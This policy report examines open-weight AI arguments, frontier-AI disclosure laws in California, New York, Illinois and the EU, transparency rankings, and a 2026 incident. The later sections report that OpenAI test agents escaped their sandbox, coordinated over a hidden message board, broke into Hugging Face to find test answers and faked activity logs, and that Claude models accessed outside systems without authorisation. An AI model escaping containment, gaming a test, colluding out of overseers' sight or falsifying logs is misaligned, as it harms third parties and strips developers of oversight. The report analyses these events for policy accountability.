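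Spreading AI development among many could reduce the danger of single points of failure. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recall in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many computers ran the same software. But open models can create the same problem. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) cites over 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 of Meta's Llama as evidence of experimentation, but many of these may have inherited the same weaknesses from the model they were built on.

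Huang's case is also about American leadership. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI*, he argues that the United States should move faster instead of closing itself off, and that open systems like Linux helped it lead in computing. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he also said that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models. These positions are compatible but rest on different arguments, since researchers can learn about safety from a good open model made in any country, while only American models do much for American leadership.

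Nvidia also has a financial interest in open models. They are cheaper and could leave more of the AI industry's revenue for hardware, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) pointed out. Companies with closed models have the opposite interest. Hsiao (2026), in *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI*, cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for tighter controls.

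### Giving defenders the attackers' tools

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case for spreading defensive tools. They contrast nonproliferation with resilience. Nonproliferation means trying to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open weights. Resilience means accepting that powerful AI will spread and trying to make society better at withstanding harm. Nonproliferation fails badly if someone steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, because nobody has prepared for that.

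The best example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* comes from computer security. For years, automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it crash, have found vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download these tools, but Kapoor and Narayanan explain that they mostly helped defenders, who had deeper access to the systems they were testing. A company can test its own program before selling it, while an attacker usually has to wait until it is released.

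But the two admit that earlier changes were painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. The two expect that AI could upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. An attacker can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital first has to find the money, test the tool and repair old equipment without interrupting care. If that takes a year, having access to the same tool doesn't help the hospital much.

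The argument for equal access is even weaker in biology, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen doesn't make everyone else immune to it, whereas a model that finds a software bug can often help fix it. Kapoor and Narayanan would focus defences on the later steps of an attack, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These are sensible measures that would also help against attackers who don't use AI. They suggest that society could cope with open models, but they don't provide a reason to release them.

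Resilience also requires governments to spend money and work together, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has done little of this so far. If that continues, open models could arrive without the defences meant to make them tolerable.

### Letting many people experiment

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation" in a 2014 book of that name. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. He thinks courts and regulators can deal with most problems as they arise, and warns that governments will prevent many of the best outcomes if they base policy on worst-case scenarios.

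Proponents argue that spreading AI development among many makes it safer because nobody knows in advance which research will work. Verdon describes civilisation's research as a search algorithm that explores more when it has more starting points. Konwinski expects researchers with less money than the largest companies to try designs and alignment techniques that those companies overlook. He also points to the internet, whose inventors let anyone build on its protocols and so made possible industries that no company could have planned.

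Planned research has an advantage where nobody can make money from the result, or where an experiment needs a billion dollars' worth of chips. But five companies with similar methods seem unlikely to be better at finding unexpected ideas than those five plus thousands of others.

Permissionless innovation worked so well for the internet because when someone builds a bad website, it fails and others learn from it. But if someone releases a model that makes it much easier to start an epidemic, others will learn from it too late to prevent the harm. Thierer's rule allows exceptions for such cases, so much of the disagreement is about how strong the evidence must be before the government steps in.

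A guest essay in AI Frontiers similarly proposes permitting open models by default and restricting them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't deal with. It argued partly that the best models of August 2025 gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but that has to be shown again for each more capable generation.

### Releases that nobody can recall

The AI Frontiers essay acknowledges the main objection, which is that a dangerous ability may be discovered only after release, when it may be impossible to withdraw the model. It argues that the developer is only one of several lines of defence. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can fix vulnerabilities and laboratories can refuse to sell dangerous materials.

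This works if the other defences are good enough, but it fails against a danger that nobody anticipated. The developer of a closed model can switch it off when such a danger is discovered. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this advantage is temporary because open models are only months behind the best closed ones, though they accept that restricting access might help in the short run. A few months could be valuable if defenders use them to fix the vulnerabilities that the closed model has found.

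The objection becomes more serious as the number of developers grows. Suppose that 20 developers each have a model that would be dangerous to release. All of them are well-meaning and test their models carefully, but each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. The chance that at least one releases a dangerous model is therefore

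1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member effectively decides for everyone. To bring the total risk back to 5 percent, each of the 20 developers would have to cut its error rate to about 0.26 percent.

Real developers' errors are probably correlated, because they use similar tests and read the same research. If the correlation were perfect, either all 20 would be wrong or none would, and the chance of a dangerous release would fall to 5 percent. Suppose instead there is a 50 percent chance that all 20 rely on the same test and reach the same verdict, and that otherwise they judge independently. The risk is then about 35 percent. The average number of mistaken releases is one in each of these cases, but correlated mistakes come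 in clusters. If a single release does all the damage, because anyone can then copy the model, this clustering makes harm less likely.

Supporters of decentralisation can argue that teams who think independently are more likely to catch a flaw than teams who think alike. If 20 research teams each have an independent 5 percent chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is 64 percent. If they all think alike, it falls to 5 percent. The same arithmetic makes independent judgement dangerous when each team can make an irreversible release, because only one has to misjudge the risk.

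This suggests keeping research decentralised while making release decisions less so. AI Frontiers would accept a requirement for outside evaluation before release if necessary. Suppose each developer in the example needs the agreement of an evaluator who also has a 5 percent error rate. If the evaluators' errors are independent too, the chance that both miss the danger in a given model is 0.25 percent, and the chance of at least one dangerous release among the 20 falls to about 4.9 percent. An evaluator who only repeats the developer's tests would reduce the risk much less. None of this would stop a developer who doesn't care whether the model is dangerous.

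In the 2023 essay that Nielsen quotes, Buterin concluded that decentralised groups are bad at responding to harmful behaviour, which is why even very democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a board. He drew this conclusion from advising a crowdfunding scheme for public goods, where many participants hated his proposal to let people pay to reduce a project's funding as well as to increase it.

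### The strongest systems

Some supporters of open models make an exception for the most powerful ones. Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that companies lose control of the models they release openly, and he was mainly worried about larger future models. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will probably develop like earlier technologies, but they concede that open releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend promoting open models cautiously for now and being ready to change the policy if needed.

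The criticism of d/acc that Buterin found most compelling was that there may not be enough time for it to work. Air filters, secure software and better vaccines might protect the world if it had 50 years to build them, but superintelligence may arrive much sooner. In that case, speeding up defence isn't enough, and someone has to slow down the dangerous work. He prefers to start with liability, mostly for users, but also for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, so that they have a reason to secure it.

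If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could require weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Without all three, every such chip would stop, including armies' chips, but ordinary laptops would keep working. He considers even this a stopgap, because he expects that what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

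## What must developers disclose, and what do they disclose?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have made some disclosure compulsory, but no government has adopted anything like Buterin's emergency limit on computing power. Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws closely follow SB 53.

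### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer and has a few light duties. Most of the law applies only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A startup that had raised billions of dollars but had no revenue would therefore have only the light duties, however capable its model. Anthropic's proposed cutoff could have covered such a company, because it also counted research or capital spending. By January 2027, and every year after that,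 California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions.

The law deals only with catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
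- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Discrimination, invasions of privacy and harm to a single user therefore fall outside the law. Like SB 1047, it also excludes the risk from information that people can already get elsewhere. But the information has to be available from "a source other than a foundation model", so a company can't excuse its model's advice on pathogens by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same advice.

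### The framework and the model report

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how the developer tests for them, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews all this before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. They also include how it secures unreleased weights, responds to incidents, uses outside evaluators and makes sure that its staff follow the framework. Another subject is how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

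SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of this. A company could decide that only an extraordinarily dangerous model needs special safeguards, publish that decision and still comply. The law does make the company's own promises enforceable, since breaking its framework is a violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) adds that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

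Companies must review their frameworks every year. They can weaken a framework, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

The second public document is a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, which the developer must publish by the time it deploys the model. Every frontier developer must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Most of these details appear on an ordinary product page. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and anything else they did to follow the framework. They can put this information in a system card, the long technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

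The developer chooses its own tests and the public gets only summaries, as under Anthropic's proposal. The duty begins only at release, so a company doesn't have to report publicly on a model it keeps for its own use.

### What only the state sees

California deals with internal use through confidential reports. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public can't request these summaries under California's public records law.

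*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* points out that the law doesn't specify what the summaries should contain. It proposes asking companies how long their models work without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether they have tested if a model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it. The law's present wording allows a company to leave out all of this information. A regulator who received it every quarter could see whether people were losing track of what the models did.

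Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
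2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

This list is surprisingly narrow. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model, SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt, when it might be too late to do anything about the copies. Only reports of the fourth kind of event can warn the state before any harm occurs, and the developer is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to implement SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough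 information about serious incidents.

From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report containing only anonymous, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because the law covers very few companies, the office may have to leave out much of the detail to keep them anonymous.

### Whistleblowers, redactions and penalties

SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It covers dangers that don't involve anything illegal, as the California report had recommended. Employees can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company, but the law doesn't protect them if they go to a newspaper. If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing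 evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

However, these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the complaint.

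Under SB 53, developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But the law gives no agency a routine right to read that text, so a company that redacted too much might never be caught.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A $1 million fine is no more than 0.2 percent of any large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't.

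The law also supports wider access to AI development. It sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but this part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended text in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's thresholds and ten subjects almost word for word, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to run the law, which large developers pay for. These developers must file a statement naming their main owners before they can operate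 a frontier model in New York.

Earlier drafts of New York's law included outside audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final law has neither.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require an independent audit of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, though perhaps only on the developer's premises and without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report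 within 30 days of receiving it.

This fixes a large gap in California's law, since somebody outside the company will see what the company removed. But the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the disclosure rules and its own framework, and whether its internal controls work, not whether the model is safe enough to release. A company with a weak framework could follow it and pass.

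The EU's AI Act covers many more developers. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) lists three of the duties that Article 53 places on developers of general-purpose models: they must prepare technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, and provide a summary of their training data. The Act exempts some open-source models from some of these duties. For models with "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires developers to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

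Developers can show that they comply with EU rules by signing a voluntary code of practice, which requires those with the riskiest models to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Most of the safety information goes to the regulator, but developers must publish a summary of their training data. California's SB 53 makes companies publish their safety frameworks, and a separate state law covers training data.

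| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025 |
| Threshold for the main safety duties | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | 10^25 operations |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
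| Yearly compliance audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York and Illinois set shorter reporting deadlines than California, but these may matter less than they seem to because both states copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. A developer in either state would have only 72 hours to report a theft of model weights that led to an injury, but wouldn't have to report a theft that injured no one.

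### Federal policy in December 2026

The federal government has no comparable law and has relied on an agreement with the companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president, at the launch, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

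The administration has since become more specific. In October its AI task force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four central goals of the accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which draws on a Reuters story. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date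 for board reviews.

If the companies keep to the accord, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But it is nonbinding, so a company that missed a deadline or dismissed a critical auditor wouldn't be breaking the law. The Illinois act also specifies what the auditor may read and what the company must publish afterwards.

Members of Congress have proposed going much further than disclosure. In December 2026 Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compared three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators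 inside the companies. None of the three has become law, and none would override stronger state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weaker federal law that overrode it could leave the public with less information than it has now.

### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest measure of what companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities compile it by giving each company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it has published enough information. Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. For example, one indicator is whether a company discloses its five main sources of a particular kind of training data.

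In the 2025 edition, 34 of the indicators concern what goes into a model, including 20 on data and nine on computation. The rest cover the model itself, how the company releases it, and what happens when people use it.

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies for that edition and scored 13. Seven submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers gathered public information with the help of an AI agent and checked its findings by hand. The companies could then clarify their practices and improve their disclosures before the researchers finalised the scores.

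The Index weights every indicator equally, so a company can earn as many points for publishing how much energy a training run used as for describing how it tested for a dangerous capability. A high score means that a company publishes a lot about many subjects, but it doesn't measure how well the company informs people about catastrophic risk. Someone worried mainly about biological weapons would need to look at the individual indicators.

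### What companies disclose

The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. IBM came first in 2025 with 95, the highest score in any edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, and the other ten companies averaged about 30.

IBM's score is good evidence that companies can disclose far more than they usually do, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI or Google could publish the same things as easily. The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more documentation than consumers do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little benefit in a very good one. If so, the "race to the top" that Bommasani and colleagues hope for is less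 likely.

Companies disclose least about the data and computation they use to train their models, how people use the models, and how the models affect the economy. Many also withhold basic facts about the models themselves, such as their size and architecture. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero for this kind of information in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

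Developers disclose more about their tests of capabilities and risks, but often not enough for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. Without that information, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model solved a problem or repeated an answer from its training data.

SB 53 will do little to improve disclosure on the subjects where it is weakest. The law requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments, which they tend to do already, but doesn't require them to disclose anything about training data, computation or economic effects. The EU's rules are more likely to improve disclosure about training data.

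The law and the Index also cover rather different companies. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies in the Index, reported in 2024 that it had trained a model with 6 × 10^23 operations. That is about 170 times less than California's threshold, so the company was far from having to disclose anything under SB 53.

### Did companies become less transparent in 2025?

The drop from 58 to 40 may partly reflect changes to the Index itself. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, but the 2025 edition revised them heavily. It merged some, added new subjects such as how companies acquire data, and required more useful information for each point. A company that published the same information in 2024 and 2025 could therefore have lost points.

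The rise from 37 to 58 is also hard to interpret as a trend, because the researchers looked for public information themselves in 2023 but asked companies to submit reports in 2024. The companies that did so made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher.

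The 2025 edition also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored poorly. Without them, the average score would have been about 49 instead of 40.

Still, some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The new indicators can't easily explain the largest drops, because they applied to every company. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while Amazon lost two and Anthropic five. Mistral didn't submit its own report in 2025, which may have lowered its score, but Anthropic didn't submit one either.

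All these scores date from before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the law has made companies more open. They are more useful as a baseline for later editions, if the indicators stay the same.

### What the safety frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies, which are the documents that matter most under SB 53. Their 65 criteria draw on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They think a good framework states the probability and severity of the greatest risk the company will accept. It also pairs measurable signs of danger with measurable standards of protection, and commits the company to pause development or deployment until it meets those standards.

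The companies' scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. All of them scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already listed. Many wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate", and often didn't say who would make the final decision.

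These grades are harsh partly because of the standard. Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, while nobody knows how to calculate the probability that a new model will help cause an epidemic. Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks rather than their practices, so a careful company with a short framework would have scored badly. They also mainly checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, which could make a framework look better than it is.

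The criteria are also much more demanding than SB 53, so a low grade doesn't mean a company would break the law. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it defines its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a company that describes a vague threshold has arguably done that. This is a serious weakness in a law that relies on companies following their own frameworks, because an attorney general could hardly prove that a company had failed to do something it only promised to consider.

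A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the best practices would earn 75 percent and the median company scored 20. Improvements to governance are the easiest to demand, because appointing a senior risk officer or an internal auditor doesn't require new science. Illinois's auditors may put some pressure on companies to make these improvements, because they will have to assess whether a company has given senior staff the power to carry out its framework.

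Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A few companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so one company's lower standards could give the others an excuse to lower theirs. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification for any material change, but the justification doesn't have to be good.

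## Does disclosure lead to safer conduct?

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too little time to tell whether it has prevented any accidents. The evidence from AI consists mostly of a few cases in 2026, and in the most serious of them the state decided that the law didn't require a report. Economists have measured the effects of disclosure much more carefully in restaurants, hospitals and mines, with mixed results.

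### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models were running as agents, so they could take many steps towards a goal without human direction. They got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

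About 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board for sharing discoveries, and about 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A Politico article quoted in the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the agents got into five customer datasets, but that Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or data.

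Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, at first told the public more about it than OpenAI, which had caused it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were its own. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives had pressed for more detail and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The following week, according to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post.

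The full report, published on 26 August with a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), was much franker. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents using the message board and getting onto the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff repaired the affected system, but those leading the response didn't know how the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

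Who noticed first is still disputed. OpenAI says one of its own security alerts led it to the agents on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. California's attorney general writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

### Why California didn't require a report

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Nobody was hurt in the attack, so it did not qualify under the rules on loss of control or stolen weights, and the damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

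That left the rule on deception, which doesn't require any harm. It applies only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined the rule's requirements shortly after the attack, when nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide their activity or had simply used every available means to finish the task. The case for deception became stronger in late August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, another AI research group. According to Mission Local, the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

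The deception must also have served to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and faking logs while escaping from a sandbox seems to qualify. Finally, the deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to find out whether the models would deceive it or attack a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 excludes this kind of evaluation, which is too broad a reading of the exclusion.

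The hardest element to satisfy is that the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought that an attack with no injuries and limited financial damage was too remote from a catastrophe, and that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the harm it could do. A reasonable argument on the other side is that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and hundreds of agents had done both. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". But the law doesn't specify how much the risk must increase, or compared with what.

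Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI and METR published their reports more than two weeks later, so the evidence of faked logs was not yet public. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

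The state might not have learned much about the attack from a compulsory report. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, a report includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's first post contained more than that and was published long before a 15-day deadline would have passed.

The narrow definition probably mattered more in May. If the law had covered any loss of control, with or without an injury, and the 15 days had begun when OpenAI's staff saw agents using the internet without permission, the state would have received a report by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack. But officials might also have missed the significance of a warning that OpenAI's security leaders didn't understand.

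Arnold and Llerena object that the definition depends on facts a company often can't establish before an investigation, such as whether a model was being deceptive or whether the risk has increased. A report is supposed to help with that investigation. They would require companies to report stolen models and losses of control even when nobody is harmed, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or poor security. Companies could include most of these in periodic reports, so they wouldn't have to write long documents during an emergency. Arnold and Llerena would also give agencies the power to demand further details.

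Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, thought the bill's compulsory audits could have helped prevent such incidents. Those audits would have started in 2026, so an auditor might have begun work at OpenAI before July, but could easily have been too late to help.

### What publicity changed

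After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on the latest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also began to require monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, uses tools in training or tests. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

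It's hard to know how much of this was due to publicity. The agents had also taken over part of OpenAI's own research network, which would have been a good reason to improve security even without publicity. But OpenAI had responded poorly to the warnings in May, which stayed inside the company, and it made these changes while outsiders were demanding answers. Fifteen states called for transparency in early August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later. OpenAI even asked California for stricter rules (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

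Anthropic's reaction is better evidence that disclosure can change what companies do. According to the California Assembly's paper, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A setup mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic might have discovered this eventually, but it seems to have looked because another company had admitted to a similar failure. Meta also disclosed an incident within days, and none of these cases triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

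Other incidents may have stayed secret. KQED pointed out in July that silence from companies such as Google DeepMind and xAI didn't prove that their models had never escaped. Reuters later reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company hadn't disclosed.

Publishing safety promises has also not been enough to make AI companies keep them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers, KQED reported. The companies did so even though anyone could compare the old promises with the new ones.

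### The lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and misled people by assuring them that it ran such tests under strict control.

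According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard about roughly a third of them. The undisclosed incidents may have been less serious, but outsiders can't judge that from a total.

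Bonta writes that when he subpoenaed OpenAI for the details, it gave him public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had been transparent and constructive. The company pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its new system for disclosing misbehaviour by its models.

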